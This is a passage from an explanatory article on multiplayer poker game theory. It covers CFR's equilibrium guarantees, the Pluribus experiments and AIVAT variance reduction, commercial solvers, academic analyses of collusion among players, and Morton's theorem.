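Low regret still produces a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a moderator draws one combination of strategies at random from a list and tells each player which strategy to use. Before the draw, each player may refuse and commit to a fixed strategy instead. If nobody would gain by refusing, the list is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In self-play, the list is the record of the strategies the players used on each iteration.

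Suppose the first two players in the matching game both choose A on half the iterations and both choose B on the other half. Each earns an average of 1.5. A player who always chose A would earn 2 on half the iterations and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1, and one who always chose B would average 0.5. Neither player has any regret, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

CFR, however, outputs a separate average strategy for each player and not the joint record. Here each average is to choose A half the time and B half the time. Two players who do this independently match on A in a quarter of games and on B in another quarter, and earn

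1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.75

which is half of what they earned in training. Their strategies are not an equilibrium either. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, so either player would gain by always choosing A.

Regret matching would avoid this outcome. Starting from random play, both players would switch to A after the first round and stay there. The guarantee still allows the outcome, but CFR often does better than its guarantee.

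*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) showed that players with no regret can even end up with a strictly dominated average strategy, meaning that some other strategy does better against every possible opponent. This can happen in the matching game if we add an option C that earns 1.2 whatever the other player does, and against which A and B earn nothing. Alternating between matching on A and matching on B still earns 1.5 on average, so neither player regrets ignoring C. But the even mixture of A and B never earns more than 1, so C always beats it.

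A stricter concept, the correlated equilibrium, requires that players still have no reason to disobey after hearing the moderator's instruction. Whether computers can find one efficiently in games with several rounds of decisions, such as poker, is a long-standing open problem. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves that the task belongs to PPAD for any number of players, so it is no harder than finding an ordinary equilibrium. The paper also proves that finding one whose list is no longer than about the square of the game's size is PPAD-hard, even with two players. Even with a fast method, the lack of a moderator to coordinate players at a poker table would remain a practical obstacle.

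### What CFR still rules out

CFR does give some assurance about individual actions. In two-player Kuhn poker, which has three cards, a player should never call with the lowest card or fold the highest. Once both players avoid these errors, betting first with the middle card becomes a mistake, because the lowest card will fold and only the highest will call. Gibson calls such actions iteratively strictly dominated and proved that, under two conditions, CFR stops using them.

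One condition is that the opponents keep reaching the situation often enough, since otherwise the regrets there hardly change. The other is that it becomes rare to reach an information set where no action has positive regret, because regret matching may choose a bad action arbitrarily there. Gibson could not prove that the second condition holds, but measured such cases in two abstractions of three-player limit hold'em, where they eventually came up less than once per iteration. Brown and Sandholm state the result for all finite games without mentioning either condition.

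Avoiding dominated actions can be enough to play well in a very small game. Gibson ran a tournament of two-player Kuhn poker that included a program which avoided them and otherwise played at random. It tied on average with each of three exact equilibrium strategies and won more in total than they did, because it took more from the weakest players. But Gibson found three-player hold'em too complex to analyse for dominated actions beyond blatant errors such as folding the best hand. Ganzfried and colleagues argue that so few actions are dominated in full hold'em that the guarantee is useless there.

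Gibson also proved that most of the guarantee holds for two-player games that are almost zero-sum. If the players' payoffs always add up to within *d* of zero and their average regrets are at most *e*, neither player can gain more than 2(*e* + *d*) by abandoning their average strategy. This would apply to poker games in which the casino takes a small fee from each pot. In tests on a reduced form of hold'em with bonuses and penalties added, CFR came much closer to equilibrium than this limit implied.

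With three or more players, no theorem shows that the average strategy is better than the latest one, so Gibson proposed keeping only the latest. In three-player limit hold'em, the latest strategy reached the same standard of play as the average in about a tenth of the iterations. Dropping the average also halves the memory needed, which leaves room for a finer abstraction.

CFR did well in three-player competition despite lacking a theoretical guarantee. Gibson's three-player limit hold'em program won both three-player events in the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It distinguished hands finely in only 0.023% of betting sequences, chosen because they came up often or involved large pots. In the event scored by total winnings, it earned 28 ± 5 mbb/game, while its three opponents lost between 4 and 12. Ganzfried and colleagues caution that such events had few entrants, whose quality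 was uncertain, so even a clear win is weak evidence of strong play.

### Games that split into pairs

MacQueen and Wright looked for multiplayer games in which self-play still has a guarantee. They started from polymatrix games, where each player in effect plays a separate two-player game against each opponent, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. If all the players' payoffs also add up to a constant, the players' average strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form an ordinary equilibrium, and computers can find one efficiently. The matching game does not qualify, because the third player's loss depends on whether the other two match, which no sum of separate results against each of them can reproduce.

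This structure alone does not protect a player. Offense-Defense has it, and the relaxed defender could still lose two chips. The attackers could profit in their separate games against the defender, and only their rivalry with each other stopped them from doing so. MacQueen and Wright therefore added a second condition, subgame stability, which requires that when the whole table is at equilibrium, each pair is also close to an equilibrium of its own two-player game.

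Most games meet these conditions only approximately. Suppose a game's payoffs differ by at most δ from those of a game that splits into pairs, and that no player could gain more than γ within any pair. With *n* players, a change in the opponents' strategies can then cost a player who learned by self-play at most

(*n* − 1)γ + 2δ

The first term adds up what each opponent could take separately. The second allows for the approximation error, once for the result before the change and once for the result after it. The formula assumes that the opponents choose their actions independently of one another.

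*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games between two teams of two, where teammates share a payoff built from pairwise terms.

Poker with three or more players is not exactly a sum of two-player games, because a bluff against two opponents works only if both fold. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Bad Card, in which a player who stays in with a bad card loses unless both opponents fold. If only one opponent folds, the result does not change, so if the game were a sum of two-player games, the result would not change when both fold either. But both opponents hold good cards, and folding a good card is a dominated action that self-play learns to avoid. Without those folds, the game is exactly a sum of two-player games.

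MacQueen and Wright therefore proved a version of their theorem that requires the two conditions to hold only among strategies that self-play produces. Its guarantee is narrower because it covers opponents who also learned by self-play, but not people or programs that play in some other way.

They tested this version on three-player Leduc hold'em, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. They trained strategies with CFR+ from 30 random starting points, searched for the closest game that splits into pairs, and repeated this procedure 30 times. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004 in the game's payoff units, so the limit was 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026. The limits averaged about two and a half times the largest losses found when strategies from different runs played each other. Both δ and γ were much higher in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend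 on shared conventions. This was expected, because Hanabi strategies from separate training runs fail badly together.

The experiment also overturned an earlier result. In 2010, Abou Risk and Szafron reported that a player could gain 0.130 by abandoning CFR's average strategy in three-player Leduc, and later papers cited this as evidence that CFR fails to reach equilibrium in that game. MacQueen and Wright found that a player could gain at most 0.017 with CFR and 0.013 with CFR+. CFR came close to an equilibrium, at least in this game, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

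MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of multiplayer hold'em, whether professionals or programs, also keep to a part of the game that nearly splits into stable pairs. This would explain why self-play has worked there, but hold'em is too large to calculate δ and γ directly.

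## Pluribus against professionals at six-player tables

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em knowing that no theorem guaranteed it would play well. Self-play might not lead to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy might still lose. They therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, instead of one that plays an equilibrium. Only matches against people can test this, so the evidence for Pluribus is statistical and comes from two experiments in 2019.

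### A blueprint for $144

Pluribus, like Libratus, began with a blueprint strategy that it learned by self-play on an abstraction. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and used less than 512 GB of memory. The Libratus blueprint had taken about 6 million core hours, almost 500 times as many. Brown and Sandholm put the cost of the final Pluribus blueprint at about $144 at the cloud prices of the time, excluding research, earlier versions and computation during play.

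The blueprint took few computing resources to train, partly because it was coarse. It distinguished all 169 kinds of starting hand, but on each later round it sorted every possible hand into just 200 groups, whereas Libratus had used 2.5 million on the turn alone. Pluribus considered between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision, which Brown and Sandholm chose by hand from the sizes that earlier versions had tended to use. The abstraction contained 665 million betting sequences, but training reached only 414 million of them. The program set aside memory for a sequence only when it first came up, which more than halved the memory it needed.

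Pluribus followed this blueprint only before the flop and calculated a new strategy in every later round. Before the flop, it calculated a new strategy only if an opponent's raise differed by more than $100 from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remained. With five or six players left, it rounded unusual raises to a nearby size, as Claudico and Libratus had done.

### Why it could not solve to the end of the hand

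When Libratus solved a subgame, it always calculated to the end of the hand. This requires much more computation with each additional player, because each player adds decisions to every betting round, and each way of playing one round leads to all the possible ways of playing the next. The game tree therefore grows exponentially with the number of players. Brown and Sandholm judged that useful search on the flop with more than three players is probably infeasible unless the search stops before the end of the hand. They estimated that stopping early reduced the computing power and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000. Facebook AI (2019), the research group that Brown had joined, stated that the older methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

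DeepStack's neural network offered another way to stop the search early, but training it required solving a huge number of situations, each with different probabilities for the players' hands. This already took a lot of computation for two players, and Brown and Sandholm doubted it was feasible for six.

Pluribus stopped early only where it had to:

| Stage of the hand | Where the search ended |
|---|---|
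| Before the flop | At the end of the betting round |
| Flop, three or more players | At the turn card or after the second raise, whichever came first |
| Flop, two players | At the end of the hand |
| Turn and river | At the end of the hand |

### Four ways of continuing

A search that stops early needs a value for each position where it stops. The simplest choice is to assume that everyone follows the blueprint from there, but this can make the values misleading. Suppose the blueprint folds too often to large bets on the river. A search on the flop would then overvalue hands the program could bluff with later, and an opponent would profit by calling more often than the blueprint does.

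Pluribus instead let every player still in the hand choose among four strategies for the rest of it. One was the blueprint, and the other three were versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Brown and Sandholm made each biased version by multiplying the probability of the favoured action by five at every decision, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on a decision where the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%.

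| Continuation | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Biased towards folding | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Biased towards calling | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Biased towards raising | 11% | 33% | 56% |

The search treats the choice of continuation as another action and uses CFR to compute it along with the rest of the strategy. All players choose at the same time and may randomize. A player must make the same choice at all stopping points they cannot tell apart, so the choice cannot depend on the other players' hidden cards. With three players in the hand, each choosing among four continuations, there are 4³ = 64 combinations at each stopping point.

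The version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes shows why this helps. Its equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, which a simple one-move search could not find. Suppose Player 2 can now choose at the stopping point between always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors. If Player 1 plays each option a third of the time, Player 2 will choose rock, and Player 1 will lose

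1/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

of a unit on average. Only the 40-40-20 mixture stops all three continuations from making a profit, so the search now finds the equilibrium.

Brown and colleagues had proved in 2018 that, with enough continuations, this kind of search yields part of an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. The proof does not show that four continuations are enough for hold'em or cover games with more than two players. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that a very small number of continuations gives very strong strategies in practice, and that the method also works beyond two-player zero-sum games.

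In the 2018 version, only the opponent could choose a continuation, while the searching player had to follow the blueprint. This gave the opponent an advantage that does not exist in the real game, so the program played too defensively. Pluribus removed the imbalance by letting the searching player choose too.

The search also requires an estimate of how likely each player is to hold each hand. For every player, including itself, Pluribus kept a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It updated these probabilities by assuming that everyone had played the strategy it had calculated for them. Brown and Sandholm chose this method, called unsafe search, because it usually does better in direct matches, although it lacks a guarantee. It was also about four times as fast, since the program could ignore hands that a player would already have folded. To reduce the risk,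 Pluribus restarted each calculation from the beginning of the current betting round, which allowed for the possibility that opponents had played differently earlier in that round.

Pluribus took between 1 and 33 seconds for each search and ran on two processors, while Libratus used 100 processors. When six copies of Pluribus played each other, a hand took 20 seconds on average, about half as long as professionals usually need.

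### The two experiments

All the human players had won at least $1 million at poker. Every hand began with 10,000 chips per player, or 100 big blinds.

In one experiment, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played against a single copy of Pluribus. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents: Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game after adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 25. The one-tailed p-value was 0.028, meaning a program with no advantage would do at least this well about once in 36 such experiments. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* puts a strong professional's usual win rate at around 50 mbb/game, so a true rate of 48 against elite opponents would be impressive.

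In the other experiment, one professional faced five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Pluribus beat them by 32 mbb/game on average, with a standard error of 15 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.014. Facebook AI later reported that a third player, Linus Loeliger, finished almost level. Many consider him the best in the world at six-player no-limit hold'em.

| Professional | Average loss to the copies (mbb/game) | Standard error |
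|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | 25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5 | 10 |

The three lost 23 mbb/game on average. If their results were independent, the standard error of that average is about 10, so the overall finding still holds with Loeliger included. But the data are not good evidence that Pluribus was better than Loeliger himself. Brown and Sandholm also caution that the gap between Elias and Ferguson could reflect luck, skill or Ferguson's habit of folding in difficult, unfamiliar situations.

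### How AIVAT removes luck

Brown and Sandholm calculated the win rates in both experiments with a version of AIVAT adapted for more than two players, rather than from raw chip counts. DeepStack's developers had also used AIVAT. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) proved in *AIVAT* that the original method is unbiased.

An example shows how AIVAT corrects for the program's own random actions. Suppose Pluribus raises a quarter of the time in some situation and calls otherwise, and AIVAT's rough estimates value a raise at 80 chips and a call at 40. The average value before the choice is then

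0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50

If Pluribus raises and wins 300 chips, its adjusted score is 300 − 80 + 50 = 270. If it calls and wins 300, the score is 310. The correction is −30 a quarter of the time and +10 otherwise, so it averages zero. It would average zero with any other estimates too, because Pluribus's probabilities of raising and calling are known exactly.

AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program might have held. In the river example, a balanced bettor has the best hand in two out of three bets. If the caller calls, the best hand wins 200 and a bluff loses 100. The caller can't see the bettor's cards and would have called in either case, so AIVAT gives the bettor

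2/3 × 200 − 1/3 × 100 = 100

whichever hand the bettor really had. Pluribus suits this method because it works out what it would do with every possible hand before it acts.

In two-player no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues found that correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%, while full AIVAT reduced it by about 68%. The number of hands required is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so full AIVAT requires about a tenth as many hands.

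AIVAT cannot correct for the random choices of human players, because nobody knows their probabilities. It therefore gives a much more precise result for Pluribus than for any of the 13 professionals. For the matches against five copies, Brown and Sandholm further reduced the effect of luck by replaying every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracting that copy's result. A copy playing against copies of itself wins zero on average, so this did not bias the score.

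### Pluribus finished behind in chips

Pluribus lost about 70,000 chips, or seven full stacks, over the 10,000 hands against the five professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, calculated from the published hand records that it lost 70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88.

The chip count alone is weak evidence against Pluribus. The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted win rate runs from about −240 to +100 mbb/hand, which includes the adjusted win rate of 48. Without AIVAT, reducing the standard error from 88 to 25 would have taken about 124,000 hands.

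The gap between −70 and +48 is not suspiciously large either. If the luck that AIVAT removed was unrelated to the score that remained, its standard error was

√(88² − 25²) ≈ 84 mbb/hand

A gap of 118 is 1.4 times that figure. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one in six experiments.

Luck in the private cards does not seem to explain the deficit. Brown and Sandholm's supplement lists each professional's result after subtracting the blueprint's estimate of what the dealt private cards were worth. Weighted by hands played, these results give the humans a lead of about 73 mbb/game, almost the same as in raw chips. The other corrections, for the shared cards, Pluribus's own random choices and the other hands it might have held, therefore turn its loss into a win.

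Outsiders cannot repeat that calculation, because it requires Pluribus's action probabilities. Kim and Sandholm did not have them, so they could correct only for luck in the cards. Their three card-based estimates ranged from −98 to −22 mbb/hand, with standard errors of 75 to 99, so none shows whether Pluribus was winning or losing.

Kim and Sandholm also showed how someone could misuse AIVAT. Its estimates can be arbitrary, but they must be fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm fitted estimates to the Pluribus hands afterwards and made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they "proved" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player had won, and also that each had lost. They state that the 2019 results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT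 with this flaw. Sandholm co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent check.

### How strong the statistics are

The 95% confidence interval for Pluribus's win rate against the five professionals is

47.7 ± 1.96 × 25.0

or from about −1 to +97 mbb/game. It just includes zero. The result passes the 95% test only because Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which asks whether Pluribus was profitable and ignores the possibility that it was losing. This is a reasonable question for a program designed to win, but the test is easier to pass. The two-sided p-value is 0.056. The professionals' lead over Claudico, which Carnegie Mellon called a statistical tie, fell in the same range.

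Facebook AI reports a one-tailed p-value of 0.021 for the same experiment. The difference probably comes from 13 hands that the professionals played after reaching 10,000, which Brown and Sandholm left out of their analysis. Including them raises the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game, which gives a p-value of 0.021 with the same standard error. The result is not very precise, since so few hands can shift it this much.

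The matches against five copies provide somewhat stronger evidence. Using the unrounded average of 32.7 and standard error of 14.9, the two-sided interval for Elias and Ferguson runs from about 3 to 62 mbb/game. Neither experiment is convincing alone, but the combined evidence is stronger. Pluribus's win rate was 2.2 standard errors above zero in these matches and 1.9 in the other experiment. Adding these and dividing by √2 gives 2.9, which a program with no advantage in either format would reach only about once in 500 attempts. Pluribus therefore probably had an edge over these players under these conditions, but the edge could be anywhere from very small to very large.

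### What the conditions left untested

Brown and Sandholm gave each of the 13 professionals a fixed alias, so the players could follow each other's habits without knowing who was behind each name. Pluribus was not disguised, so the players could look for its weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to identify one another, not to mention the experiment to anyone during it, and not to collude intentionally with any player.

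Each professional was paid for his own results, at a rate per hand of

$1 + $0.005 × *X*

where *X* was the player's win rate in mbb/game after an adjustment for luck, with limits at −120 and +120. A player who won 40 mbb/game would therefore earn $1.20 a hand. The total prize money was $50,000 however much Pluribus won or lost. Taking chips from another professional paid as well as taking them from Pluribus, and the professionals as a group earned nothing extra by beating the program. Brown and Sandholm wanted to reproduce the incentives of an ordinary cash game, and the scheme does so fairly well. But it means that the experiment did not test Pluribus against players who cooperate, whether by agreement or simply because they share an interest in beating it.

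The professionals also had little chance to study Pluribus together. The most active one played only 9,121 hands, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents, and four of the 13 played fewer than 1,400. Facebook AI nevertheless claims that the players had "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt".

Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not know who its opponents were, so five copies at one table could not collude intentionally. But the copies shared a strategy from a single training run, and only the human's strategy came from elsewhere. Some of the professionals' losses might therefore come from a mismatch between their strategies and the program's, as in three-player Kuhn poker, and not from mistakes. A table with five programs from separate training runs could help distinguish this effect from the program's skill, but Brown and Sandholm did not report such a test.

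The experiments also do not show how much Pluribus would win from weak players or how it would do with deeper or shallower stacks. Facebook AI acknowledges that the approach may not succeed in every multiplayer setting. It points out that poker gives players limited opportunity to communicate and collude, and that self-play can fail in very simple games that require coordination.

### What players learned from Pluribus

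Pluribus learned without human games, so its play offered a check on professionals' rules of thumb. One such rule is that players should not "limp", or enter a hand by just calling the big blind. Pluribus tried limping early in training but gradually stopped doing it in every seat except the small blind, where the player has already put in half the big blind. Another rule is that a player who ended one betting round with a call should not open the next with a bet, but Pluribus did this far more often than professionals do.

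Elias thought the program's greatest strength was its ability to mix its actions. People try to do the same, he said, but most can't do it in a perfectly random and consistent way. Michael Gagliano, another professional, noticed several plays that people were not making at all, especially in bet sizing.

### Commercial solvers for up to nine players

Players can now get similar advice from commercial solvers. GTO Wizard, the company behind the two-player benchmark, sells a tool that it advertises for tables of up to nine players. According to *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026), the version released in September 2026 calculates strategies for the first betting round with stacks of up to 250 big blinds and can account for tournament prizes. It reportedly solves most situations in about a second, whereas changing a single setting used to mean waiting around half an hour.

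The solver handles nine players only before the flop. It lets at most three continue to the flop because, according to a reply on the company's feedback board in *Ultra multiway tool needs to allow for overcalls*, it can simulate the later rounds for no more than three. Users there complain that once somebody has called a raise, only the big blind may also call. The other players must therefore fold or raise with hands that might do better by calling. This could also distort the solver's advice to the first raiser, who never faces a fourth player on the flop.

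Players also use the tool to review the later rounds of hands within the three-player limit. Robinson (2026), in *This is How The Pro's Play Multiway Pots…*, applies it to a tournament hand in which three players saw the flop.

None of these descriptions gives an accuracy figure for more than two players. The Slumbot match and the claim of "close to zero" exploitability in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* concern only the two-player game. Poker Academy advertises an average "Nash Distance" of 0.6% in *GTO Postflop Solver*, also only for hands with two players left.

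A solver could still measure how much any one player would gain by changing strategy alone. With three or more players, a small gain would show that the strategies are close to an equilibrium of the solver's simplified game, but it would not limit how much someone using one of them could lose at a real table. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) had already made this point about three-player limit hold'em in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*.

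GTO Wizard's tool can also replace the equilibrium opponents with fixed "player profiles". *When to Open Shove vs. Different Player Profiles* (Carter, 2026) uses them to study when a player with 25 big blinds or fewer should go all in before the flop against opponents who are too cautious, call too often or play wildly. The profiles resemble the biased continuations in Pluribus, which were meant to protect it against several kinds of opponent at once. A player who selects a profile is instead looking for the best response to one kind of opponent, and may lose money if the real opponent plays differently.

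## Collusion, agreed and tacit

Two opponents who change their play together can win chips from a player who has made no mistake, as the attackers could in Offense-Defense. They can sometimes do this without an agreement.

Players collude explicitly when they make an agreement or share information, and tacitly when each sees that going easy on another is profitable and does so without communicating. A player can also lose because of the combined effect of opponents' play, even when none of them intended it. Szafron and colleagues showed that in three-player Kuhn poker, Player 2 can shift winnings from Player 1 to Player 3 without changing their own.

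Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, distinguish two forms of explicit collusion. They use "cheating" for access to information that the rules hide, such as a partner's cards, and "collusion" for legal actions that two players choose for their joint benefit. For example, one partner may re-raise every time the other raises, whatever cards either holds. Everyone else must then pay twice as much to continue, so the pair wins more pots uncontested.

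Partners can also gain by telling each other their cards. Suppose a player has four hearts after the turn and needs a fifth. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance of getting one is about 20%. If a partner signals holding two other hearts, only 7 of the remaining 44 cards will help, and the chance falls to 16%. The player can then fold in some pots where an honest player would call and lose money.

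### Two against one at heads or tails

A three-player game shows how much the kind of cooperation matters. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others.

Choosing each side half the time is an equilibrium. Against two opponents who do this, a player who picks heads is the odd one out a quarter of the time, matches both opponents a quarter of the time, and matches exactly one of them half the time. The average result is

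1/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0

Tails earns the same, so nobody gains by changing.

If two of the players always pick heads, the third, who still picks heads or tails with equal probability, is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses 1 per round on average. The other two win 0.5 each. They need no agreement to keep picking heads, because when one of them always does, the other gains 0.5 on average by picking heads and loses 0.5 by picking tails.

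The third player can escape by always picking heads too, which is another equilibrium and earns everyone 0. Regret matching would reach this equilibrium quickly. Playing heads would have lost nothing, so the regret for heads grows by 1 per round, while the regret for tails falls by 1.

The third player cannot avoid losing if the pair secretly flips a coin before each round and both partners pick the side it shows. The third player is then the odd one out half the time, whatever they do. Regret matching does not help, because always picking heads or always picking tails would also have lost 1 per round on average, so the player keeps losing without having any regret.

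| How the other two choose | Result of mixing evenly | Result of the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each mixes evenly, independently | 0 | 0 |
| Both always pick heads | −1 | 0 |
| Both follow a hidden coin | −1 | −1 |

The pair do not have to communicate during play, because a list of random choices that both memorise beforehand works as well as a coin. But they do need some private agreement. Without one, they can coordinate only on a pattern visible at the table, which the third player in this game can also see and match.

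### What a team gains by planning

Game theorists call a group of players with a common payoff a team. In 1997, von Stengel and Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which the members choose independently and guarantee the team as much as they can against a single adversary. No equilibrium gives the team more, according to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023). In heads or tails, this guarantee is 0, because whatever probabilities the two members use, at least one of heads and tails lets the third player break even or better. With the hidden coin, the team can guarantee itself 1 per round.

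*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compared teams that cannot coordinate, teams that can agree on a plan beforehand, and teams that can also communicate during play. In one of its examples, here with ten options, an adversary picks a number from 1 to 10. One team member sees the number but takes no action, and the other two win only if both name it.

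- If the two guess independently, the best they can guarantee is a 1% chance of winning.
- If they agree on a random number beforehand, the chance is 10%.
- If the third member can tell them the number, they always win.

With more numbers, the differences grow without limit, but they were much smaller in games that Celli and Gatti generated at random. In three-player games with about 2,000 possible endings, communication during play could in theory be worth more than 45 times as much as an advance agreement, but the average ratio was below 2. Random games are a poor model of poker, so these averages give little idea of what colluders could win at a real table.

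The most blatant form of cheating, in which team members share everything during play, is the easiest to analyse. The team acts as one player who sees both hands, which makes the game an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Celli and Gatti proved that a computer can solve it efficiently. If the members can only plan beforehand, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient solution would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. It is harder because the team behaves like one player who, in effect, forgets the first member's cards when the second member acts.

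Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018), in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, avoided the memory problem by reformulating the game. The team first secretly chooses a complete plan for one member. The other member, who knows the plan, then plays a two-player game against the adversary, who doesn't.

In three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, each player has 16 information sets with two actions each, so one team member has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 plans and two members have about 4 billion combinations of plans. But Celli and Gatti had proved that an optimal team never needs to mix more combinations than the adversary has sequences of actions, which is 33 in this game. Farina and colleagues' algorithm therefore builds up a short list of combinations by repeatedly finding the team's best combination against the adversary's average play so far, and then the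 adversary's best reply to the team's average play.

### Colluding at Kuhn and Leduc poker

Farina and colleagues tested the algorithm on three-player Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em with decks of different sizes. Two players agreed on a plan before each hand but could communicate during it only through their visible bets. The table shows the pair's winnings in thousandths of a chip per hand, with the average over the three seats in the last column.

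| Game | Lone player acts first | Lone player acts second | Lone player acts last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 41 | 26 | −45 | 7 |
| Kuhn, 5 cards | 43 | 16 | −28 | 10 |
| Kuhn, 6 cards | 51 | 27 | −25 | 18 |
| Kuhn, 7 cards | 59 | 29 | −26 | 21 |
| Leduc, 9 cards | 233 | 209 | 148 | 197 |
| Leduc, 12 cards | 199 | 142 | −22 | 106 |

Farina and colleagues remark that the team won by colluding in almost all the games. The columns for individual seats overstate this, because some seats lose even without collusion, as the first seat does in four-card Kuhn poker. The average over the seats, in the last column, is a better measure of how much the lone player loses to collusion, because each player would average 0 if everybody followed the same equilibrium and the seats rotated.

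By that measure, collusion helped the colluders in every game except the smallest. The lone player still came out ahead in five of the seven games when acting last, because the advantage of seeing the others act first outweighed their coordination.

The values are approximate because Farina and colleagues stopped the algorithm after 1,000 iterations, and at least one is slightly too low. In four-card Kuhn poker, the pair lost 45 thousandths to a lone opponent who acted last, but they could have limited the loss to 42 thousandths by using one of the equilibria that Szafron and colleagues found.

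Both Leduc games have fewer than a thousand information sets per player, yet the algorithm took 11 to 14 minutes to come within 2% of the range of possible payoffs and had not come within 0.5% after 24 hours. Celli and Gatti's earlier algorithm ran out of memory on both. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) reports a method several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones in large games. Hold'em is still far larger than the games in these experiments, so nobody knows how much an optimal pair of colluders could win from a program such as Pluribus.

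### Checking down against a player who is all in

The most familiar form of cooperation in real poker happens when one player has bet all their chips and two others have called. The all-in player can no longer act, but the other two can keep betting against each other for a separate side pot. If neither bets, which players call "checking it down", both hands reach the showdown and the all-in player has to beat both.

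A pair of aces beats one random hand about 85% of the time and two random hands about 73% of the time. Suppose a player with aces is all in for 100 chips before the flop, and two opponents with random hands have each called. The table shows each hand's average share of the 300 chips if the opponents check until the showdown, and if one of them raises and the other folds.

| Hand | Checked down | One opponent folds |
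|---|---|---|
| Aces | 219 | 255 |
| Opponent who stays in | 40.5 | 45 |
| Opponent who folds | 40.5 | 0 |

The opponent who raises gains 4.5 chips, and the aces gain 36. In a cash game, each opponent therefore has a small incentive to make the other fold, though together they would do better by checking. In practice the player who folds usually has the weaker hand, which makes the shift smaller. A player with a strong hand also has a reason to bet, because the other may call with a worse hand. Two cash players who always check it down against a third give up some of their own winnings, which makes sense mainly if they pool them.

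Tournament prizes can remove this conflict. In a satellite tournament, the prizes are equal places in a larger event. Suppose three players remain, two places are available, and the player with the aces is all in against the other two. If the aces lose, both opponents win a place, whichever of them takes the pot. Checking it down raises the chance that the aces lose from 15% to 27%. A bet that pushed one of them out would win chips that no longer matter and make the aces less likely to lose.

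Here checking is the best play for each opponent separately, so they don't need to agree on it or trust each other. Most tournaments pay more for higher finishes, so chips keep some value and a player with a very good hand may still want to bet. But every elimination moves the remaining players closer to a larger prize, so they often have an incentive to cooperate against an all-in player. If one of them suggests aloud that they check it down, the same play becomes explicit collusion.

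### Morton's theorem

Opponents can also hurt a player by making mistakes. In a two-player game, one player's mistake is always the other's gain. Andy Morton, a poker player who wrote in an internet discussion group in the 1990s, pointed out that this isn't always true with three players. A bad call can lose money for both the caller and the player with the best hand, and that money goes to the third player.

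Suppose three players are waiting for the river card, and nobody will bet after it comes. Player A is ahead and has bet. Player B, who is drawing to a better hand, has called. Player C has a weaker draw and must pay one more bet to stay in. If C calls, the three win with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, which add up to 1. If C folds, A wins on all the cards that would have helped C.

Let the pot hold *P* bets before C decides. Calling earns C an average of

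*c* × *P* − (1 − *c*)

so it is a mistake if *P* is less than (*a* + *b*)/*c*. If C folds, A's share of the pot is (*a* + *c*) × *P*, and if C calls, it is *a* × (*P* + 1). A therefore wants C to fold whenever *P* is greater than *a*/*c*. In pots between these two sizes,

*a*/*c* < *P* < (*a* + *b*)/*c*

C's call is a mistake that also costs A money.

If A wins 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, the range runs from 7 to 9 bets. With 8 bets in the pot, C loses 0.1 of a bet by calling. A also loses 0.1, because 70% of C's bet is worth less than the 10% of the pot that A loses when C calls. B gains 0.2. Without B, *b* would be 0 and the range would disappear, so the effect requires a third player.

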